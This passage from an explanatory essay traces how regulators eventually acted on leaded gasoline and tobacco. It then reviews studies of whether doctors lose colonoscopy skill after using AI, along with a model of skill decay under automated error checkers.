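The FAA also took back some of Boeing's powers. In 2019 it began issuing the airworthiness certificate for each new MAX itself, and it later did the same for the 787. In 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of these certificates. Each one confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. Because the certificates are a check on production, we can't infer from the 2025 change how much of the next design the FAA will examine itself.

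Congress also tried to end the exception for crew alerting. The 2020 act barred the FAA from certifying any new airliner without a modern alerting system after December 2022. Two more versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval as that date approached, and Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if all versions worked the same way. Congress exempted the two versions on condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

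## What finally brought action on leaded gasoline and tobacco

Two crashes within five months led regulators to ground the 737 MAX. Leaded gasoline and cigarettes harmed far more people, but over decades and mostly without an event that anyone could date. Governments eventually acted on both, and because the evidence came in stages, we can ask what people knew at each stage and why it did or didn't persuade them to act.

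### Five deaths in one week

In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which is when fuel burns unevenly and wastes power. Leaded gasoline went on sale in February 1923, and workers who made the concentrated additive began to die that September. *ETHYL* (Kovarik 2005) records seven deaths over about a year at plants in Ohio and southern New Jersey. Nobody outside the companies recognised that these deaths were connected. In October 1924, five men died within a week at a Standard Oil refinery near New York City, after delusions so violent that several workers were put in straitjackets. The story made front pages around the world, and New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of the fuel.

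*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) reports that the manufacturers suspended sales on 5 May 1925 and that the US Surgeon General held a conference two weeks later. Everyone there agreed that the factory deaths had to stop. The Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, promised to make the plants safe.

It was harder to say what the exhaust would do to the public. Thomas Midgley of General Motors had pointed out that more than 10,000 filling stations had sold the fuel for over a year without any reports of ill effects. But the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson had warned in an April speech that "conditions will grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public or the government noticed (quoted in Mielke, 2018, *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*). He also told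 the conference that 999 doctors in 1,000 would not recognise a mild case of poisoning from inhaled lead. If he was right, the lack of reports was poor evidence that nobody was ill.

The conference asked for an expert committee, which examined 252 men, most of them drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service left further research to the industry, and sales resumed in June 1926 after a thirteen-month pause. The deaths had triggered a response, but it dealt only with the factories where they had happened.

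### Exposed people as the baseline

The industry's leading scientist was Robert Kehoe, a doctor hired by General Motors in 1924 who became Ethyl's medical director. At the conference, he promised that the makers would stop selling leaded gasoline as soon as anyone showed an actual danger, but said they would not abandon such a useful product because of mere opinion.

Nriagu, drawing on the historian Alan Loeb, points out that this rule suited the sellers whether or not the fuel was harmful. They were right to continue if it was harmless, and if it was harmful, the public would bear the damage during the long time it took to prove it. The industry could also delay that proof, because for about forty years it funded nearly all American research on lead, most of it in Kehoe's laboratory.

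The industry had a fair reply, which its supporters were still making in 1975, that nobody can prove any substance absolutely safe. But the 1926 committee had already suggested a middle course, which was to allow sales and keep investigating at public expense. (Federal law now requires regular reviews of air-quality standards.)

Kehoe's research rested on a bad comparison. He found lead in workers at the Dayton plant who didn't handle the additive, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998), by the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman, himself a prominent opponent of the industry, describes what followed. When critics objected that the plant had contaminated these workers too, Kehoe went to a village outside Mexico City, found lead in its residents, and took this as confirmation. But his own measurements showed lead in the pottery the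 villagers ate from. His mistake was like testing whether software has weakened a radiologist's skill by comparing her with colleagues who use the same software.

Kehoe argued that the body excretes about as much lead as it takes in, and that lead does no harm below a certain level. He set that level at 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) for adults, by looking for symptoms a doctor could detect. The average American was well below it, so he saw no cause for concern. Meanwhile, the use of lead in American gasoline grew to more than 100,000 tons a year by the early 1950s and at least 200,000 tons by the early 1970s.

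### Patterson's estimate of natural lead

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came across lead contamination while using lead in meteorites to estimate the age of the earth. His samples contained too much lead, and he traced the excess to the chemicals he used, the air and his own hair. He built an exceptionally clean laboratory to keep it out. Other researchers had been measuring contaminated samples with contaminated equipment, which made high levels look natural.

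In 1965 Patterson published an estimate of how much lead people absorbed before industry began to spread it. He concluded that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount, and that city air contained about 2,000 times as much lead as it once had. Patterson thought the levels Kehoe called normal were only typical. Caltech's *Getting Lead Out* quotes his conclusion that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult".

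The comparison with the distant past was strong evidence that the exposure was unnatural, and samples of old ice and ocean sediment later confirmed that lead had risen enormously. The comparison was weaker evidence of harm. Patterson argued that poisoning is a matter of degree and that doctors might be unable to detect its milder effects, but he had little data on those effects.

Kehoe reviewed the paper and recommended that the journal print it so that others could demolish it. In 1966 both men testified before a Senate subcommittee. Kehoe said that lead in Cincinnati's air had not risen since 1937. According to Needleman, the early samples had come more often from industrial sites, so the change in sampling could have hidden a rise. When the chairman asked Kehoe whether he was certain, he replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive", which was probably true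 because hardly anyone else had been able to get funding.

### Catalytic converters and blood tests

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required car makers to cut three pollutants other than lead by 90%. Catalytic converters were the best way to do this, but lead ruined the platinum inside them. So from 1975, most new American cars needed unleaded gasoline, for reasons unrelated to lead's effects on people.

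The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also proposed a rule in 1972 to limit lead in gasoline on health grounds. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* recalls that the official who wrote the rule struggled to find scientists willing to support it publicly. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel, which included Kehoe as a consultant but left out Patterson, found no conclusive evidence that low concentrations of lead in the air were raising people's blood lead.

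In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut the average lead content of gasoline from 2.2 grams a gallon to 0.5 by 1979. Ethyl sued and won in 1974, but the full appeals court reversed the decision in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act allowed the EPA to act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. This was the opposite of Kehoe's rule. According to Kovarik, none of the lawyers in the case knew about the 1920s debate. When Chicago banned leaded gasoline in 1984, the New York Times called the ordinance the first of its kind, although the paper had covered the bans sixty years earlier. Fisheries researchers would call this forgetting generational amnesia.

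By then, researchers had better evidence of harm. Needleman and his colleagues collected baby teeth from about 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth record past exposure better than blood does. In 1979 they reported that children with more lead in their teeth did worse at school, even after allowing for family circumstances. A scientist working with the lead industry later accused Needleman of manipulating his data. The EPA's science advisers dismissed the accusation, and researchers in other countries found similar effects.

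A national health survey showed how much gasoline contributed to the lead in people's blood. Annest, Pirkle and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Levels between 1976 and 1980*, reported that average blood lead fell by 37% while the lead in gasoline fell by about half. Any two quantities that fall over the same four years will be correlated, so the researchers had to rule out other explanations. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that blood lead fell from 15.8 to 10.0 µg/dL, that the decline appeared in both sexes and in all races and ages, and that sampling and laboratory errors could not explain it.

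The survey suggests that gasoline contributed far more to blood lead than Kehoe's estimate for air implied, partly because lead from exhaust also settles on soil and food. Kehoe had estimated that people took in as little as one-twentieth as much lead from the air as from food and drink. If that were right, and exhaust reached people only through the air, halving the lead in gasoline should have made little difference to blood lead. If blood lead kept falling in proportion to the lead in gasoline, removing all the lead from gasoline would have cut blood lead by about 74%. In 1994, CDC reported that blood lead had fallen 78% between 1978 and 1991, although other sources of lead had also declined.

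In 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in gasoline from 1.1 to 0.5 grams a gallon, and in January 1986 to 0.1. In its cost-benefit analysis, the agency found that the savings on health care and car maintenance would far exceed the extra cost of refining. That comparison could not have been made in 1925, when the industry could put a value on the benefits of lead but its critics had no figures for the harm. Catalytic converters would probably have ended leaded gasoline anyway as older cars wore out, but 40% of American gasoline was still leaded in 1985, so the health rule ended its use sooner.

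Congress banned the remaining sales of leaded gasoline for road vehicles starting in 1996. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling it for cars, 98 years after it first went on sale.

### A reference value that follows exposure

American health authorities repeatedly lowered the blood lead level at which they called for action for a child, as evidence accumulated of harm at lower levels.

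| Year | Level for children (µg/dL) | How they set it |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1972 | 60 | Detectable symptoms |
| 1972 | 40 | Judgement about harm |
| 1985 | 25 | Judgement about harm |
| 1991 | 10 | Judgement about harm |
| 2012 | 5 | 97.5th percentile of young children |
| 2021 | 3.5 | 97.5th percentile of young children |

*CDC Updates Guidelines for Children's Lead Exposure* (Betts, 2012) reports that in 2012 CDC replaced its fixed "level of concern" with a reference value, the level that only 2.5% of children aged one to five exceeded in a national survey. The first value, 5 µg/dL, raised the estimated number of children needing follow-up from fewer than 100,000 to about 373,000. CDC planned to update the value every four years, but the first update took nine.

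The blood lead reference value is a rolling baseline that tightens as exposure falls. A child whose blood lead would once have seemed unremarkable now stands out, which gives her parents and doctor a reason to look for the source. But *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* (Ruckart, Jones and colleagues, 2021) explains that scientists know of no safe level of lead in blood, and that the value mainly identifies the children with the highest exposure.

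The same method would work badly if exposure rose. If every child's blood lead doubled between surveys, the recalculated reference value would double too, and still only 25 children in 1,000 would exceed it. In the mid-1970s, American children under six averaged 16.5 µg/dL, so the method would have set a value above that. A child with 15 µg/dL, more than four times today's reference value, would have fallen below it. CDC could avoid this problem by lowering the value when exposure falls but never raising it, and by reporting the average alongside it.

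Doctors also disagree about how to respond to a low blood lead level. Paulson and Brown (2019), in *The CDC blood lead reference value for children*, objected to using 3.5 µg/dL to guide treatment, because the damage at such levels is subtle and doing so would put doctors in an untenable position. They would rather remove lead from children's surroundings before children are exposed. Gottesfeld and Cory-Slechta (2019), in *Letter to the editor re*, agreed that prevention is best, but argued that parents can't take precautions if nobody tells them their child's exposure is unusually high. Their case for informing parents is persuasive, since a doctor who has no treatment to offer can still help a family find the source.

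### How researchers linked lung cancer to cigarettes

Lung cancer was rare in the nineteenth century. Machines made cigarettes cheap from the 1880s, and in 1912 the physician Isaac Adler suggested that smoking might be causing a rise in lung tumours. Routine death statistics later showed the rise clearly. According to *Medicine and the Public*, lung cancer incidence among British men over 45 increased sixfold between 1930 and 1945.

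Sceptics of the link between smoking and lung cancer had reasonable objections. *Can yesterday's smoking research inform today's shiftwork research?* describes a dispute over whether more people were getting the disease or doctors were finding more of it. X-rays had improved, and more people were living long enough to develop cancer. But those changes should have raised the figures for men and women alike, and the increase was much larger among men. Car exhaust was still a plausible alternative to smoking as the cause, because men were more exposed to it.

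The long delay between smoking and cancer, about 25 years according to *This is not a pipe*, made the link harder to see. If cigarette consumption grows by 5% a year, it more than triples in that time, so this year's deaths reflect a level of smoking less than a third of today's. A government that judged the danger from current deaths would greatly underestimate it. For the same reason, a year of trouble-free sales at filling stations did not show that leaded gasoline was safe.

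German researchers published small case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer in 1939 and 1943, but few English-speaking scientists noticed them. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, published large ones. They asked lung cancer patients and similar people without the disease about their past habits, and found that the patients were much more likely to have smoked. But the patients might have remembered their habits differently because they were ill, and the researchers might have chosen a poor comparison group.

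Cohort studies avoided relying on memory by recording people's smoking first, then tracking who died. According to *Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States*, these studies found that smoking 35 cigarettes a day multiplied the risk of dying from lung cancer by 40, and by 1954 scientists considered the link proven.

### Doubt as a strategy

In 1953 the tobacco companies began a public counter-attack, promising to pay for research, emphasising every unanswered question and saying that the link between smoking and cancer was unproven. Nriagu compares this to Kehoe's approach to leaded gasoline, since both industries could always find some uncertainty and left their critics to remove it. Lawsuits and leaks, mostly in the 1990s, revealed internal documents showing that the tobacco companies had privately accepted much of what they disputed in public. Someone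 at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

One common suggestion was that a hidden trait, perhaps genetic, made some people both more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Simple arithmetic shows how strong such a trait would have to be. Suppose that smoking is harmless, that the trait multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*, and that *p*₁ of smokers and *p*₀ of non-smokers have it. The death rate among smokers, divided by the rate among non-smokers, would then be

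*R* = [1 + *p*₁(*k* − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(*k* − 1)]

*R* can't be larger than *k* or than *p*₁/*p*₀. In the seven cohort studies available by 1964, the overall ratio was 10.8, so the trait would have to raise the risk at least 10.8 times and be at least 10.8 times as common among smokers. Even if every smoker had it and only one non-smoker in twenty did, it would have to multiply the risk by 22. *Cigarette Smoking and Lung Cancer* quotes researchers who made a similar argument and added that nobody had found or even suggested such a trait.

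This argument works because smoking has such a large effect. Ordinary lead exposure has a much smaller effect on a child's schoolwork, so a modest difference in family income might explain it. That left Needleman's results more open to attack, and researchers studying other slow-building harms will probably face the same difficulty if those harms affect many people slightly.

The Surgeon General's committee published its report on smoking in 1964. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes how the committee weighed 25 case-control studies and the seven cohort studies. All but two of the case-control studies found a statistically significant link with lung cancer. The committee rejected two American Tobacco Company studies that had found no increase in deaths. The company had compared its employees, many of them heavy smokers, with the general population, which also included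 many smokers and people too ill to work. It also had no record of which employees smoked. As with Kehoe's studies, a poor comparison group had made a harmful exposure look safe. But other teams had published dozens of tobacco studies by then, whereas Kehoe had had little competition.

### Sixty years of falling smoking rates

In 1965, the year after the report, 42.4% of American adults smoked. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Adult Cigarette Smoking Continued to Fall in 2025* (2026) gives the latest figures from a CDC survey, 9.9% in 2024 and a preliminary 9.1% in 2025. The remedy was slow, as the build-up of damage had been, with the smoking rate falling by an average of about 2.5% a year.

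WTOP's *US adult cigarette smoking rate hits another all time low* (2026) attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, smoking bans, education campaigns and changing attitudes. The report gave governments a reason for such measures, but it took decades for governments to adopt them and for smokers to respond. About 7% of adults now use e-cigarettes, so nicotine use has fallen less than smoking.

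Researchers can track this decline with the survey, but surveys can lapse. According to CIDRAP's *Public Health Alerts*, routine public reporting of adult smoking rates was recently interrupted, and outside researchers analysed the 2023 and 2024 data themselves.

### What made the difference

An unexposed comparison was important in both cases. Researchers could easily find non-smokers in the same towns as smokers, but nobody in America had escaped lead, so Patterson had to look for his comparison in the distant past. This probably helps explain why the scientific dispute over lead lasted longer. But good evidence didn't bring quick action in either case. Lead use in gasoline kept growing for several years after Patterson's paper, and two in five American adults still smoked fifteen years after Doll and Hill's.

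Routine measurement helped in both cases, but it came much later for lead. Officials had been recording causes of death long before anyone suspected cigarettes, so the rise in lung cancer appeared in existing figures. The national blood survey came half a century after the decision to allow leaded gasoline. If the Public Health Service had followed its committee's advice in 1926, it might have found the rise in lead earlier, though its first results would have been crude. According to *Lead in Air, Soil, and Blood*, laboratories could not widely measure small amounts of lead until the late 1960s.

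Catalytic converters gave car makers a reason to want lead out of gasoline, which health evidence had not done. General Motors had helped found Ethyl, but it sold its share in 1962 and later needed unleaded fuel for its new cars. Regulators can't count on such luck, but they can look for companies that would benefit from removing a harm.

Smoking had already been declining for three decades when the tobacco documents became public, so their disclosure can't explain why the decline began. But the documents discredited the companies and made it harder for them to present their doubts as honest science. For lead, the 1976 court decision was the more important one because it let the EPA act before the evidence was complete.

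Dramatic events also mattered, but their effect depended on what people did next. Residents near a lead smelter in Hoboken, Belgium, complained in the 1960s about pollution and dying honeybees, with little result. *Sensitizing events as trigger for discursive renewal and institutional change* describes how attitudes changed in the early 1970s after six cows and two horses died and people blamed the lead. Local campaigners and the media then pressed for tests on children, which began in 1974. The American deaths of 1924 also led to an investigation, but the government let it lapse before it could detect a slow harm.

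People eventually caught the harms from leaded gasoline and tobacco, so we can learn little from them about how often societies miss such harms altogether. These harms were also easier to catch because each came from a product that governments could tax, restrict or ban, and each left physical traces. Patterson could recover a baseline for lead decades after the pollution began because ice and sediment had preserved one. A gradual loss of skill or trust leaves no such deposit, so unless someone measures skill or trust early, there may be no baseline for later comparison.

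## Measuring skill loss in people who work with AI

Deskilling means losing an ability through lack of practice. Researchers have looked for it most closely among doctors who use AI to examine the bowel, and their results so far conflict.

### What a sound measurement needs

To find out whether AI is eroding its doctors' skill, a hospital needs a baseline from before they started using it. It then has to test the same doctors repeatedly with the AI switched off, because good results with the AI on may be due to the AI. It also needs a comparison group of similar doctors who never used the AI, because scores can change for other reasons.

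Suppose the radiologists' unaided score falls from 90 to 84 in the two years after their hospital installs software. At a similar hospital without software, it falls from 90 to 87, perhaps because the patients are older and their scans are harder to read. The estimated effect of the software is then

(84 − 90) − (87 − 90) = −3

Without the second hospital, the first would attribute all six points to the software. A comparison group can also reveal a hidden loss. If the second hospital's radiologists had improved from 90 to 93 through experience, an unchanged score at the first would mean that the software had kept its radiologists from improving by three points.

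Even a sound measurement can fail to show why performance fell. A doctor who does worse without AI may have lost some skill, or she may be paying less attention because she expects help. Practice would restore the skill, but her attention might return as soon as she knew that nobody else was checking.

### Fewer adenomas found after three months with AI

Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Doctors find and remove them during a colonoscopy, an examination with a camera on a flexible tube. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

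Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after, excluding the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

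Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found them in 145 of 648 (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study has a baseline and a test without AI, but no centres that never used the software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the earlier and later patients a major concern. The later patients were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas. But age can't explain much of the fall in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower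 the detection rate by six points, and the median ages suggest a much smaller change. More of the later patients were men, who have adenomas more often, which should have raised the rate.

Differences that nobody recorded are harder to rule out. In January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have had fewer adenomas. For more than a third of patients, the researchers didn't know the reason for the examination. A centre without AI would have gone through the same suspension, so comparing results with one could have shown how much of the fall was due to the change in patients.

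Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre España, suggests that overwork could be the cause, because the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. But the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. The doctors had stopped doing screening ones, so their total workload may have risen much less.

Zhou also objects that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the instrument out. Doctors who hurry the inspection see less, so patients would still have been worse off if doctors hurried on days without AI. But the centres could have dealt with that by setting a minimum inspection time.

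The study's other measures are less alarming. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be chance (p = 0.071). Doctors found six cancers before the software arrived and eight afterwards. Advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But they are rare, and the margin of error was about half the rate, so doctors could have started to miss many more of them without the researchers noticing.

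The fall was also very uneven. The five female doctors' rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The rate fell by 8 and 12 percentage points at the two centres with the highest starting rates, and by about 1 and 4 points at the other two. Budzyń and colleagues mention regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high figures to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why the rate fell most at the centres that started highest, but it doesn't easily explain why the overall rate across all four centres fell.

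Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. In 44 randomised trials that Zhou cites, AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The drop in Poland could be due to chance, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have become less observant with or without the software, which only partly made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues lean towards the last explanation. They suggest that randomised trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI because the doctors in them do worse without it than they used to.

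Lack of practice seems an unlikely cause, since the doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on the software made doctors less motivated and focused. Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study, including van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), whose letter shares the study's title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a reply printed alongside, three of the study's authors said that they had meant the study to generate hypotheses and that the field now needed rigorous trials.

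### No decline in Japan or Norway

In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed colonoscopies for three years at one Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and tracked detection rates with CUSUM, a chart for detecting drift. Fifty-three doctors did the examinations, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

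Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors improved even when they worked without AI if they had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before it was introduced. The others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the same journal, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term use of AI does not deskill doctors. It also notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the software.

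"Robust" is too strong. The matching made the patients comparable, but it did not provide a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors can improve a lot in three years, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raise a different concern about the same data. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. Henry and East suggest that the software may draw doctors' attention away from dangerous growths and toward trivial ones. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers stress that these numbers are small and that overall detection of advanced growths did not differ significantly. If AI made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 31 to 16 would occur about 4% of the time, and this was one of several comparisons. Although the concern is about how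 doctors perform with AI rather than about lost skill, it is a reason to record the size and type of growths they find, since a steady detection rate could hide a shift from dangerous growths to harmless ones.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested 13 Norwegian doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The researchers measured the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. Among the seven doctors who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that the last rate was about the same as the first.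 The rate for the six more experienced doctors did not change significantly across the three periods (28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%).

This study has no comparison group either, and the less experienced doctors could have improved anyway over the average of 17 months between the first and last phases. The study is also too imprecise to rule out a substantial loss. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

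| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 53 | 13 |
| Length of study | 6 months | 3 years | About 3½ years |
| When doctors worked without AI | On alternate sets of days | In half of the rooms | After giving AI up |
| Detection without AI | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% | Did not decline | No significant change |
| Doctors who never used AI | None | None | None |

None of these studies could have detected a decline as slow as the radiologists' 1% a quarter. That decline would lower a detection rate of 28.4% by 1.1 percentage points in a year. Researchers would need about 25,000 colonoscopies in each year to have an 80% chance of detecting the change by comparing one year with the next. The Polish study had about 700 in each period.

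### Why the results might differ

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the timing of the test matters. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so a temporary effect could have worn off in the Norwegian group. A doctor who used the software yesterday may still expect it to mark the screen. Several of these researchers cite an earlier experiment in which people's eyes moved less over colonoscopy images when AI was on. But timing can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese doctors also had AI in only some of their rooms, and their detection without it held up.

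The Polish study may also have recorded a brief dip after a new tool arrived, which would have little effect on a three-year trend. The suspension of screening may instead have changed which patients came. The difference from Norway could also be partly due to what was counted. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have been missing mainly small growths, and the Norwegian figures leave out polyps under 5 mm.

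The Polish result seems more likely to come from a change in patients, less attention on days without AI, or both, than from a lasting loss of ability. For a lasting loss to explain it, doctors with decades of experience would have had to lose a fifth of their detection rate within months, while still practising. The other two studies make it less likely that AI causes a large, lasting loss, but all three could have missed a slow one.

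### Slower learning among beginners

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) included a comparison group. The 124 American adults analysed spent about an hour solving logic puzzles, using clues to put six objects in order. Everyone began and ended without AI. For 20 minutes in between, one group still had no AI, while two groups could ask it for the correct position of an object. Participants lost points for each request, and one of these two groups lost more per request than the other.

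Every group improved in the number of objects placed correctly per minute. The gain was 1.95 for people without AI, 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The evidence for a real difference is weak, because even a test that looked only for a smaller gain with cheap help gave a probability of nearly 10% that a gap this large would arise by chance. All groups ended up equally accurate, though people with cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle and those without AI took 92. Of the 82 people who could use AI, 33 never did, so the comparison may understate AI's effect on people who rely on it.

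People who spent more of their time reasoning before they asked for help improved more. But they chose to work that way, and they may have been more motivated from the start.

The experiment also shows why researchers have to test people without AI rather than just ask them about their skills. AI users' performance with help overstated how well they did later without it. Wu and colleagues excluded eight people whose account of their AI use disagreed with the log of the session they had just finished. Workers surveyed about whether AI has weakened their skills over several months have to make a much harder judgement.

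Wu and colleagues also describe a programming experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which AI assistance weakened people's grasp of concepts and their ability to read and debug code, though some people used AI in ways that preserved their learning. The participants were learning a programming library, a collection of ready-made code, so this too was about acquiring a skill rather than losing one.

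Slower learning could still lower a profession's skill without any member getting worse. As with Pauly's fisheries scientists, each new generation would start from a lower baseline. A before-and-after study of individual doctors would miss this, because trainees who have always used AI have no earlier score. A hospital could check for it by giving each year's trainees the same kind of test, without AI, at the same stage of training, and keeping the results of the last group who trained before AI for comparison.

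### Calculators and autopilots

Losing a skill may be acceptable if people gain a better tool. Van de Sande and colleagues argue that doctors who get reliable help with spotting growths may put more effort into other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel wall to the camera. They compare this shift to the effects of calculators and autopilots, and think it becomes dangerous only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills they need when the software is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of performance with and without it.

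The benefits of working with AI can be large. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of breast screening in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those working without it. Their reading workload was also 44% lower. A hospital would probably accept some loss of unaided skill in exchange for these benefits.

Losing the ability to do long division does little harm, because someone whose calculator breaks can usually find another one. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects, however, has to fly the aircraft at once. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites simulator research by Casner and colleagues (2014), which found that pilots used to automation kept their ability to control the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. In a later study of 126 airline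 pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total experience of how well they flew a manual approach. Pilots who get little practice may differ in other ways, so neither study proves that automation caused the loss.

The FAA responded to the problem in 2013 by encouraging more manual flying, and some regulators require recent practice. But in 2016 government auditors found that the FAA lacked a good way to determine how often pilots flew manually.

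### How a better checker can weaken its users

Even an organisation that counts the full cost of its mistakes may choose to let skill decline. Gan and Gan model an organisation where people and an automated checker look for errors, for example in changes to important software. Skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice and training. The checker occasionally stops working, and staff have to manage without it. The organisation chooses the level of skill that minimises the combined expected cost of maintaining skill and missing errors.

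The model measures the ability to detect errors with an index from signal detection theory:

*d*′ = *z*(share of errors caught) − *z*(share of sound work wrongly flagged)

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Counting false alarms matters because a reviewer who flagged everything would catch every error. If people and the checker provide independent evidence, their contributions to the square of this index add up:

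*d*′² = untrained ability + trained skill + checker

Each addition to the total helps less than the one before, so an organisation with a better checker has less reason to pay for practice. Suppose staff wrongly flag 5% of sound work, untrained ability is 0.25 and trained skill is 0.48. With a weak checker worth 2.25, one more unit of skill would catch about 10 more of every 100 errors. With a strong checker worth 16, it would catch about two more of every 1,000.

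In their illustration, Gan and Gan let the checker work for a long time and then fail.

| Checker | Trained skill | Errors caught while it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

Staff at the organisation with the strong checker get no routine practice, so when the checker fails, they do little better than untrained people, who would catch 12.6% of errors. Over a long period, the organisation still misses fewer errors than the one with the weak checker (8.8% against 15.0%). Whether going without practice is a mistake depends on how serious the errors missed during a failure are. The average also understates the risk if someone is trying to slip errors through, because they would wait for the checker to fail.

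These percentages come from a simulation with assumed costs and rates of skill loss. The result also depends on the checker replacing some of what people contribute. Some tools instead make expert judgement more valuable, which could give an organisation a reason to keep more of it. Gan and Gan accept that the evidence from colonoscopy and aviation does not isolate the mechanism in their model.

Their argument about retraining depends on fewer assumptions. Suppose staff need a skill level of 1 to do their job without the checker, lose 10% of their skill each period, and get no benefit from new training until four periods after a failure. They would have to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37, to stay at or above 1 through those four periods. A plan to retrain people once the checker has failed can't protect anyone during that time.

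An organisation could instead set a minimum share of errors that staff must always be able to catch without the checker. In the illustration, a minimum of 50% adds nothing to total costs with the weak and medium checkers, and about 15% with the strong one. The organisation could also have staff flag more work as suspicious when the checker fails. If they wrongly flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the organisation with the strong checker would catch 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure, rather than 21.5%.

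### Introducing a tool in random order

Gan and Gan propose a study that would meet all three requirements for a sound measurement. Researchers would measure the skill of several teams, then give a checking tool to one team at a time, in random order. Teams still waiting for the tool would be the comparison group. At intervals, the researchers would take the tool away and test everyone on new cases with known answers, including planted errors. They would also record how much practice and training each team got. In a second randomised comparison, some teams would get extra training to see whether it prevented a decline.

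With 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones, the researchers could distinguish the medium organisation's staff from people skilled enough to catch 90% of errors without the checker, but they could not detect the skill those staff would lose in a single period without practice. To detect that loss, they would need more cases, longer gaps between tests, or results pooled from many people.

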